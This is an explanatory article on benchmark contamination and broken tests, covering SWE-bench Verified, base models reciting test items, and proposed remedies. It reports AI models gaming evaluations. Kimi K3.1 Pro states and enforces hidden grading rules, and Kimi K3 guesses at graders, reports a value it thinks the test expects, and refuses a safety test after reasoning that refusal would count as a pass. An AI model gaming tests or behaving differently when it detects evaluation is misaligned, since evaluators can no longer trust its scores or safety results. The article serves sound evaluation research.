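SWE-bench is a collection of programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a bug report or request that the project has already dealt with. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests the model doesn't see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model.

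OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests depend on a detail that the task doesn't require. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the project's own fix but not in the task description, so a model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. In another 26 tasks,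 the tests check for things that the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests check all three. The other seven tasks have various faults.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

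Leaked knowledge helps most on the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them concerns Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, so a programmer as good as GPT-5.2 who didn't already know about the parameter would have failed. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and its solution included it.

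GPT-5.2 could have done this without training on SWE-bench. Django's release notes mention the parameter, and a model that people use for work on Django should know them. But the task is set at an earlier point in the project's history, so the release notes leak the answer. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 solved them all by recall, that would account for about 6 points of its score.

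### What the three models recalled

OpenAI also looked for leaks in other companies' models. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the reference fix and the tests, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details of the task and could change its approach between turns. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in the strong cases. OpenAI published one example per model, and the examples differ a good deal in what they establish.

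The best evidence is from Gemini 3 Flash. Given only the ID of a Django task, it described the reported bug, which lets usernames end in a line break, and produced both corrected lines of code exactly. The model had seen the solution in training, but not necessarily in a copy of the benchmark. The ID contains the number of the fix on GitHub, which hosts the project, so the model may have learned the connection there.

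Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. OpenAI presents this as recall of the change made by the fix. But the fix deletes those lines, so any model working on the task would see them in the file, and GPT-5's question had already described the change. The example shows that Claude had trained on Astropy's source code, but not that it had trained on the fix.

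GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It answered with the condition used in the reference fix, `if username is None or password is None`, but put it before the code that looks for the username under another name, so some valid logins would fail. OpenAI says that the model output the exact fix, though the model itself described its answer as approximate. The hint already covered the username, so the model only had to supply the password check, which an experienced programmer might well have guessed.

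OpenAI concludes that all three models were trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. That is very likely right, since the projects are public and much discussed. But without a count of the tasks that each model recalled, the share c in the mixture formula remains unknown. OpenAI also reports evidence, without figures, that models do better on tasks they were trained on, and says that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects this exposure. Three examples are far too few to support that last claim. OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark, the fault in the tests, is better documented and would have been enough by itself.

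At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same method found some contamination there too, but less often and in milder forms, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

### Base models that write on past the answer

The probe in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives the model no hints, because the prompt contains no part of the item that the model might recall. To test a base model, researchers usually give it a few solved examples followed by a question, and their software cuts the output off after the answer. The probe disables this cut-off, so the model goes on to write another question in the same style. The model may make this question up, but if it reproduces a question from the same test that was not in the prompt, word for word and with the right answer, it has almost certainly trained on that question.

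ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, repeatedly answered a test question and then reproduced the ones that follow it in the test. When asked to solve problem 66 of HumanEval, it answered and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 with their reference solutions, including a typo from the original, "examble". After a question from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science and common sense, it produced 15 more questions in the order of the test file, and 14 of them matched the originals exactly.

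A model that had picked up these questions from separate forum posts would be unlikely to put them in sequence, so its training data probably included the test file itself or a page that lists the questions in the same order.

The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, together in one generated item. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, the model had to write the benchmark's own solution, and a different program that also works didn't count. They ran the probe on four base models and 20 benchmarks. Some of the results were:

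| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
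| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

Exact matches don't always come from training. WinoGrande's problems come in twins, like the trophy and suitcase sentences, so a model that has one twin in its prompt can write the other without having seen it. All four models matched about the same share of WinoGrande, including the two that matched little else, and the researchers don't count this as evidence of a leak. Something similar may apply to DROP, a reading test that asks several rather formulaic questions about each passage. A model can copy the passage from its prompt and write one of the other questions by chance. The four models matched between 1.9% and 3.3% of DROP, with ERNIE the lowest.

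No such explanation is available for ERNIE's results on OpenBookQA or GSM8K. These are the clearest cases of contamination documented in a released model without access to its training data.

The zeros in the table are harder to interpret because the probe detects only exact duplicates that a model can recite. It would miss semantic duplicates, as well as questions that appeared in the training data too rarely for the model to recite them but often enough to improve its answers. DeepSeek's model may therefore have benefited from test questions that it did not recite.

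The recitation also doesn't show whether anyone included the test files on purpose, since web scraping can collect them by accident. ERNIE recited four fifths of GSM8K and none of MATH-500, which could mean that some filtering worked and some didn't, or that one collection of test files got in by accident. A developer who added the files on purpose to raise scores could have produced the same output. Only Baidu could search its training data for the source.

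Contamination in base models also affects research. Many of the fine-tuning experiments compare a model's score before and after training on new material, and that comparison is hard to interpret if the base model's training data already included the test.

### An adjusted score that takes away too much

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also proposes a way to correct the scores. The researchers mark every item that a model recited as wrong, whatever the model answered in the ordinary test, and leave the number of items unchanged. They call the result the Anti-Hack score:

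adjusted score = right answers on items the model did not recite ÷ all items.

These are the averages over the 20 benchmarks:

| Model | Original | Adjusted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2% | 68.6% | 16.6 points |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 points |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9% | 78.6% | 1.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 76.5% | 1.5 points |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The researchers repeated the calculation with two matching rules looser than the strict one, including one that requires only the question to match, and the adjusted order of the four models stayed the same.

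But the adjustment assumes that ERNIE would have got every recited item wrong without the leak. In the mixture formula, S = (1 − c)p + cm, it subtracts all of cm, when the inflation is only c(m − p). The adjusted score is therefore too low by cp, the share of items that were exposed but that the model could have solved anyway. This error is small for a weak model on hard questions but large for a strong model on GSM8K. There the adjustment lowers ERNIE's score to 17%, which is implausibly low on school arithmetic for a model that handles competition mathematics.

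The published figures allow a different calculation, which leaves the recited items out altogether and scores ERNIE on the rest:

| Benchmark | ERNIE, all items | ERNIE, adjusted | ERNIE, items it did not recite | Best of the other three, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% | 50.9% |

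On GSM8K and OpenBookQA, ERNIE does slightly better than the other models even on the items it didn't recite, but on GPQA its lead disappears. The same calculation across all 20 benchmarks gives ERNIE an average of about 84%, which keeps it in first place by about four points.

This second figure is probably too high, though. If the training data contained the GSM8K test file, they also contained the fifth of its problems that ERNIE failed to recite, so those problems weren't held out either. Only six HumanEval problems remain, which is too few to support a conclusion. ERNIE's average without the leak is probably between 69% and 84%, so it could be the best or the worst of the four.

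ERNIE recited 155 of the 448 GPQA questions together with the right answer. In the ordinary test, it answered 118 of those correctly (76%), compared with 50% of the rest. The gap is a rough indication of how much recitation helps, though part of it could be due to the recited questions being easier. More surprisingly, ERNIE got 37 of the recited questions wrong. A model can evidently recite a question with its correct answer and still choose a different option when tested.

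The adjustment has some smaller flaws too. It deducts the WinoGrande matches, even though the researchers say these aren't evidence of leakage, and those deductions make up more than a third of what the models from DeepSeek and Tencent (Hy3) lose. It also treats HumanEval and HumanEval+ very differently, although they share the same problems. HumanEval+ has more tests, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced nearly all the problem descriptions in both but usually followed them with HumanEval's version of the solution, so it loses 96 points on HumanEval and 6 on HumanEval+.

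The adjusted score works well as a warning, since a large drop from the original score means that readers shouldn't rely on the original. However, the researchers use the adjusted score to rank models, and it shouldn't be used for that.

### Hidden grading rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Fine-tuned chat models don't normally continue with the next test question, so auditors have to look for other traces. In their November 2026 report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found some in a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. (This is not the Schaeffer who planted MATH problems in training data.) The model's score also dropped on MaxxBench. They used Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line and hidden tests check the results.

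*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that in 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests as though they were part of its instructions. The previous model, Kimi K3, never did this. K3.1 Pro kept following such a rule after a task file was edited to contradict it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then repeated the test with one attempt per task. In one version the model simply worked on the task. In the other, the researchers wrote the opening of its reasoning for it and asked it to list the instructions it had been given. A judge model checked for rules that occur in the hidden tests but not in anything that the model had been shown:

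| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

Nine of 63 is consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 25%, a range that includes the original 23.3%. If the two models were equally likely to state hidden rules, a split as uneven as nine to one would occur only once or twice in 100 such experiments. Chance alone would produce the difference in the second row even less often.

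A stated rule could still be a good guess. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't say how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, but music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so the model could have filled them in from general knowledge. A task about measuring radioactivity in food provides better evidence. K3.1 Pro considered adding a correction to its calculation and had a physical reason for it, but decided against it on the grounds that its instructions forbade it. The task contains no such prohibition. The value it submitted was within the range that the hidden test accepts.

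Another reason for caution is that the Kimi models make unusually frequent guesses about how their work will be graded, and some of those guesses will be right. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3, the older model, referred to a grader, a reference solution or the way the test had been made in about 61% of 2,544 runs on biology tasks. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, between 10% and 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5.

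K3's guesses about what a test's author had in mind often did little to help it. In one run, it computed a value of 17.49 for the strongest match in some genetic data, but decided that the test's author probably meant a different match and reported 17.45, the value for that match. Runs with such speculation also tended to score lower than the others. LatchBio takes this as a sign that its benchmarks are hard to game, but harder tasks may lead to both more speculation and lower scores.

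K3 speculates a lot, but it stated a hidden rule on only one of 63 tasks. If guessing explained the hidden rules, it should have stated many more. K3.1 Pro might have become much better at guessing, but a guess based on the task should change when the task changes, and Schaeffer and Räuker found that K3.1 Pro still gave the old rule after they edited the task. This editing test is the strongest evidence against guessing. The replication didn't repeat it, and the evidence would be stronger if it had done so and reported the number of edited tasks.

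The comparison with K3 also suggests that K3.1 Pro most likely learned the rules in later training, since the two models share the same pretraining. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which came out in July (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot says the new model had substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task (summarized in Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

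Reinforcement learning could teach a model hidden rules even if the model never reads the tests. If the training tasks included Terminal-Bench tasks, or close copies with the same tests, attempts that happened to obey a rule would score better and training would reinforce them. The model might then treat the rule as something it had been told. The tests are hidden from an agent while it works on a task, but the makers of Terminal-Bench host the dataset and its grading software online. A supplier of training tasks could have borrowed from the dataset without Moonshot's knowledge, or Moonshot could have used it deliberately, and the models' behaviour would look the same in both cases.

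It is also unclear how much K3.1 Pro gained. According to Maier, Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Knowing a hidden rule helps only where the task description doesn't already imply it and the model wouldn't have satisfied it by chance. Estimating the gain would require comparing K3.1 Pro's results on tasks where it stated a rule with its results on versions of the same tasks with different hidden rules.

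### Safety tests that a model recognizes

In tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, leaked answers are one worry. Another is that a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use.

LatchBio ran K3 on BioSecBench-Refusal, a test that includes requests an agent should refuse, such as helping to order restricted genetic sequences from suppliers that don't screen their customers. In one version, the prompt tells the agent to save its decision in a file called `eval_answer.json`, a fairly obvious clue that it is being evaluated. In the other, LatchBio removed every mention of evaluation and asked the agent only to write "finished" to a file at the end. K3 showed signs of recognizing a test in 26% of runs with the clue and 29% of runs without it. Both rates were nearly eight times higher than any other model's.

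K3 was taking part in a test, although LatchBio describes it as inventing a grader where none existed. Even the second version contained a clue. In one run, K3 reasoned that testing software detects that an agent is done when the agent writes to such a file. It concluded that this was probably a safety test and that refusing would count as a pass, and then it refused.

K3 didn't recall any particular item, so this isn't contamination. A model could pick up the habit from training on many other tests or test-like tasks. But the effect on the result is similar, because the refusal may be a response to the test rather than to the danger. LatchBio reports how often K3 mentioned being tested but not how often it refused, so we can't tell from its figures whether recognizing the test made K3 more cautious.

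The percentages are also rough. LatchBio found the signs by searching the models' reasoning for key phrases, and calls the results a lower bound because a model can express the same thought in other words. The search would also miss a model that recognized a test without writing so. Grok 4.5 scored zero because its written reasoning contained none of the phrases, but it may still have noticed that it was in a test. The search can also overcount, because some of the phrases are common in ordinary programming. Examples are "synthetic data", which LatchBio files under fabricating results, and "required fields", which it files under shaping the output to suit a checker.

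## Tests of the proposed remedies

### Filtering the training data

The most direct remedy for contamination is to delete test items from the data before training. Most developers who describe their filters look for word sequences, known as n-grams, that appear in both the test and the training data. The filter takes every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in each test item and removes training text that contains any of them. Shorter runs catch copies with a few words changed that longer runs would miss, but they also delete more unrelated text that happens to share a phrase.

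Spiesberger and colleagues compared the filters disclosed in nine model reports. The runs were between 10 and 20 units long, and only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check for similar meaning, without explaining it. They then rebuilt several of the filters and ran them on the duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's training data. These are the shares that each filter removed:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
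|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 shared characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13 shared words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The numbers are low partly because most of these pairs are different problems with the same solution, which a text filter isn't meant to catch. But about 15% of the CodeForces pairs match nearly word for word, and all the filters together removed only 11% of the pairs, so they must have missed more than a quarter of the near-copies.

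However, the Olmo team had already filtered this data, so the search mostly found what the filters had missed. The experiment shows that much gets past the filters, but it doesn't measure how much they remove.

Viral corner cases are especially hard to filter. "How many r's are in strawberry?" has only six words, so a filter that looks for shared runs of 13 words can't catch it. A developer could add a rule for short questions, but it would delete every page that mentions this question. The filter also needs a list of test items, and nobody keeps a list of all the trick questions on social media.

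A filter that compares meaning would catch more. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes one that combines text matching with a semantic check, and compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items. Those five million or so possible pairs are manageable, but pretraining data are far larger. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end chips just to convert their text into embeddings, and that text included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

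Even with a perfect semantic filter, developers would have to choose between leaving duplicates of test tasks in the training data and removing material that users want the model to know. One MBPP task is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate in the training data is a one-line function that does this in another programming language. Deleting all such code would remove a lot of elementary programming.

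### Marker strings

Some benchmark authors put a marker in their files, often called a canary string, and ask developers to exclude any file containing it from training data. The marker is a long random code that would never occur elsewhere by chance. Searching for one fixed string takes little computation and rarely flags a file by mistake. The marker can also help detect whether a model was trained on the benchmark, because a model that can complete the code has probably trained on a file that contained it.

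The request to keep marked questions out of training data works only if developers honour it and the marker stays attached to the questions. People who copy a question into a forum post or translate it for a tutorial usually leave the marker out, and questions that began as social media posts never had one. A model that recites the marker may not have seen the test, since the marker may also appear in articles about contamination.

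### Detecting contamination afterwards

If the filters fail, an auditor can look for traces of the test items in the finished model. Many methods, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran on GSM8K, check for unusually high probabilities on the words of a test item. Some average over all the words, and others use only the least likely ones. Any model gives a plain, predictable sentence a high probability, so a more careful method compares the result with a second model's.

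*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the order of the items instead. A benchmark file lists its questions in some order, and if that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer it. The test works as follows:

1. Compute the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order.
2. Shuffle the questions many times and compute the probability of each shuffled version.
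3. Count how many shuffled versions are more probable than the published one.

If only 4 of 999 shuffled versions score higher than the published order, the published order ranks fifth out of 1,000. With a clean model, a rank that high would occur by chance once in 200 times. The auditor therefore knows the false-alarm rate without needing a clean comparison model or held-out questions, which is rare among detection methods. ERNIE tends to recite OpenBookQA questions in file order, which is evidence of the same kind.

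The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which many hosted chat models don't provide. It can also give a false positive if the questions are sorted by topic or difficulty, because a model that never trained on them may still assign a higher probability to a sensible order. It detects only files that the model trained on in their original order, so it would miss scattered copies and paraphrases. It can't be applied to a single corner case, which has no order.

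Later training can also hide the traces. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, along with other training data. They then ran ten detection methods to see whether these could tell the two halves apart. They report how often a method ranks a randomly chosen trained question above a randomly chosen untrained one, so guessing gives 50%. Next they gave the model a short course of reinforcement learning on clean data and tested again:

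| | After fine-tuning | After clean reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the contaminated model | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| Score of a clean comparison model | 38.4% | 40.5% |
| Best detection method | 89% | 80% |
| Average of three methods based on word probabilities | 73% | 58% |

The contaminated model kept a 5-point lead, while three of the better detection methods lost most of their advantage over guessing. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compare with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. The best method declined less, but it assumes that the auditor knows what kind of data the developer used. Detection kept getting worse with more reinforcement learning.

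Forgetting doesn't explain this, because the higher score remained, and four more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data didn't hide the traces. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a feature that many reinforcement-learning methods share. A developer who accidentally contaminated a model could therefore hide the evidence without meaning to, by following the usual sequence of training.

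In a second experiment, they took models that could already reason at length and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with worked solutions as the last training step. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, and almost all the detection methods did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on the untrained half of each benchmark, so the two halves looked alike. Spiesberger and colleagues' models improved equally on both halves of MuSR, so a method that compares the halves would have the same trouble.

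These experiments used fairly small models, and two of the six benchmarks contain only 30 questions each, so individual results are noisy. But the general pattern is clear enough that a negative result from such methods shouldn't count as evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated.

### Removing leaked items or suppressing recall

An auditor who finds leaked items could drop them from the test. Chai and colleagues object that this creates a different test, whose scores can't be compared with older ones, and that any leaked items the detector misses remain in it.

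Suppose 300 of 1,000 items leaked, and the detector flags 70% of the leaked items and 10% of the clean ones. Removing the flagged items leaves 90 leaked and 630 clean items, so the leaked share falls from 30% to 12.5%. If the model answers 95% of the leaked items correctly and 60% of the others, the inflation in its score falls from 10.5 points to 4.4. The true score is still unknown, and the test is 28% shorter.

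Removing every leaked item may not be enough either. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model on a sample of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with each question included three times. The model scored 98% on the leaked questions, and a clean version scored 29%. On TruthfulQA questions that hadn't leaked, the scores were 86% and 27%. Even a perfect method for detecting and removing leaked questions would not have eliminated this second gain, because it came from questions that hadn't leaked. On MMLU, the gain on questions that hadn't leaked was much smaller, at 7 points.

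Their alternative keeps all the items and interferes with recall while the model answers. Earlier methods of this kind can overcorrect. One of them, which samples many answers and adjusts for signs of memorization, lowered the Mistral model's score on leaked MMLU questions from 89% to 22%. That is below both the clean version's score of 45% and the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Chai and colleagues make small changes to the numbers that represent the question inside the model. They train a second program to choose these changes so that the model's answers resemble those of an earlier, less contaminated version. They report that this removes most of the score inflation and only slightly worsens performance on clean questions. But if fine-tuning also taught the model a real skill, the earlier version lacks it, and imitating that version's answers could remove the skill along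 with the effects of contamination. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a suitable earlier version, which outsiders don't have for commercial models.

### Secret test sets

Keeping the questions private prevents most accidental leaks, at least until someone sends the questions to a company's model. It also stops models with web access from finding the answers online during the test.

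*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models. Public and private benchmarks were saturated to a similar degree, which suggests that secrecy doesn't help. The paper advises against relying on private test sets alone as a long-term defence.

They take the scores of the five best models, s₁ to s₅, and compute

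R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE, and saturation = exp(−R²),

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the first and fifth scores. If the five models are almost level, R is close to zero and the saturation index is close to 1. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could hardly have detected even a large benefit from keeping benchmarks private. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from 7% to 93%.

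Akhtar and colleagues also use an unusual standard error, treating a test with n items as though it had only √n, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. For MATH-500, where the top five scores lie between 98.2% and 99.2%, this gives an index of 0.92, or "very high". The ordinary formula would give about 0.14, or "low". When they tested the effect of this choice, they found that the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories.

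Even a large and precise study of saturation wouldn't settle the question about contamination. The index is the same whether a private benchmark is saturated because several models learned to do the task well or a public one is saturated because, as may happen, they all trained on the answers. If only one of the five models trained on the answers, its score would rise above the others and the benchmark would look less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues also compare benchmarks at one point in time, so they didn't measure how quickly any of them became saturated. Their results count against the hope that secrecy will keep a benchmark useful for ranking the best models, but secrecy may still stop models from raising their scores by training on the answers.

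Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI published nothing about what the benchmark contains or how anyone vetted it. By contrast, the faults in SWE-bench Verified were found in tasks that anyone could read.

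### Renewed tests

Test makers can also add new questions that models haven't been trained on. LiveBench regularly adds recently released questions, and LiveCodeBench does the same with programming problems. LiveCodeBench also records when each problem appeared, so testers can leave out those that came out before a model's training data ended.

New questions make scores harder to compare over time. If one model scores 60% on the spring questions and a later one scores 65% on the autumn questions, the autumn questions may just be easier. The tester can run the old model on the new questions, but only while its developer still offers it. Repeating some questions in every edition would help testers compare scores across editions, but the repeated questions are the most likely to leak.

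A new question can also resemble an old one. Most existing CodeForces problems have semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, so a problem written next month may already have one too.

Renewing a test doesn't guarantee that it can separate the best models either. Akhtar and colleagues give LiveBench a saturation index of 0.99, because the top five models all scored roughly 79%, within about one point of each other. The index for LiveCodeBench was 0.77.

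Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, avoid questions altogether. They collect newly published text, such as news, fiction, scientific papers and program code, and measure how well base models predict it. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely words need shorter codes. If the model gives a word the probability p, the ideal code takes −log₂ p bits. The score is

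compression rate = 100 × (total bits needed) ÷ (8 × number of bytes in the text),

and lower is better. The word "wash" normally takes up 32 bits. If the model gives it a probability of one in eight, the code takes 3 bits, or 9.4% of that.

One study measured how well 80 models compressed 7,000 samples from July 2026. Of the 25 models in the main comparison, Gemma 4 31B did best, with an average compression rate of 6.0%, and the smallest, Falcon-H1 0.5B, did worst, with 9.9%. The test has no answer key that could leak, and base models can take it without having to follow instructions. Models that compressed technical text better also tended to score higher on MMLU, though larger models generally do better on both, and leaks may have raised some of the MMLU scores.

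New text sometimes contains old material, since articles quote earlier ones and programmers copy code. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a recent publication date alone doesn't make a test clean. Some of the text from July 2026 was presumably written with AI, which could favour models that write in a similar style. Comparing scores is a problem here too, because a month with more predictable news would improve every model's score.

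The ranking also depends on the kind of text. Llama 3.1 8B predicts news better than Qwen3.5 9B does, but the order is reversed for JavaScript. Predicting text is also a very different task from answering a trick question, so a low compression rate is weak evidence of whether a model would recommend walking to the car wash.

### Equal preparation and rankings

Some researchers accept that developers will prepare their models for well-known tests, and try to make the preparation equal. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt propose fine-tuning every model on the same examples of a task before comparing them. They don't regard training on a type of task as cheating, but a model that has had more of this training will look better than an equally good one that has had less. They argue that such differences may explain why one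 model family appears superior to another.

Wang and colleagues' experiment happens to include a comparison of this kind. Before any further training, their Qwen model averaged about 27% on the six benchmarks and a Llama model of similar size averaged 15%. After clean fine-tuning, Qwen averaged 38% and Llama 33%. The gap shrank from 12.5 points to about 5, which suggests that much of Qwen's initial lead came from earlier practice with such problems. But Llama also had more room to improve, so practice may not fully explain the change.

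The first gap matters for using a model as it comes, and the second for choosing a model to train further.

Equal preparation doesn't cancel the effect of leaked answers. Wang and colleagues gave a contaminated model and a clean one the same reinforcement learning on clean data, and the contaminated model stayed 5 points ahead. To prepare every model for a set of corner cases, a tester would fine-tune each one on other items from the set, much as in the inoculation test. Some models might then learn the skill, while others might learn only a trick that works on that set. The tester would also need to be able to fine-tune every model, which rules out many commercial ones.

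After such preparation, a score no longer describes the model a company sells, so the models' ranking is the main useful result. Hardt, who also helped design the Ladder, favours rankings over absolute scores more generally. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. The rebuilt ImageNet test is good evidence for relying on rankings, because scores fell on the new images but the order of the models hardly changed.

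Rankings are less reliable if only some of the models trained on the test. ERNIE could be the best or the worst of four base models, depending on how much the leaked answers helped it. The order can also depend on how the testers chose the questions, as Phang and colleagues found when they filtered benchmarks with different models. A buyer also can't tell from a ranking whether the best model is reliable enough.

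### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for publishing scores. Anyone publishing a score should also report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests impose, what checks for leaks they ran and how uncertain the result is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should report a second score for that part. The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks.

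Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place, but that benchmark turned out to have similar faults. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, judged about 30% of them to be broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI published the overall result of its audit but didn't say which tasks were broken.

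That omission matters because only about 70% of the tasks were sound. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The model may have met requirements that the descriptions leave out, which would suggest a leak, or the broken tests may have accepted wrong solutions. With a label for each task, anyone with the model's results could check which explanation was right and compute its score on the sound tasks alone.

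An audit trail can't correct a contaminated score, and its section on leaks would be only as reliable as the methods used to detect them. Some companies already disclose possible contamination. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it added a note to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score saying that labs had seen evidence of memorization, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. A reader can't tell from such a note whether the score is too high by one point or by twenty. A second score, calculated only on tasks not flagged for memorization, would give at least a rough idea.
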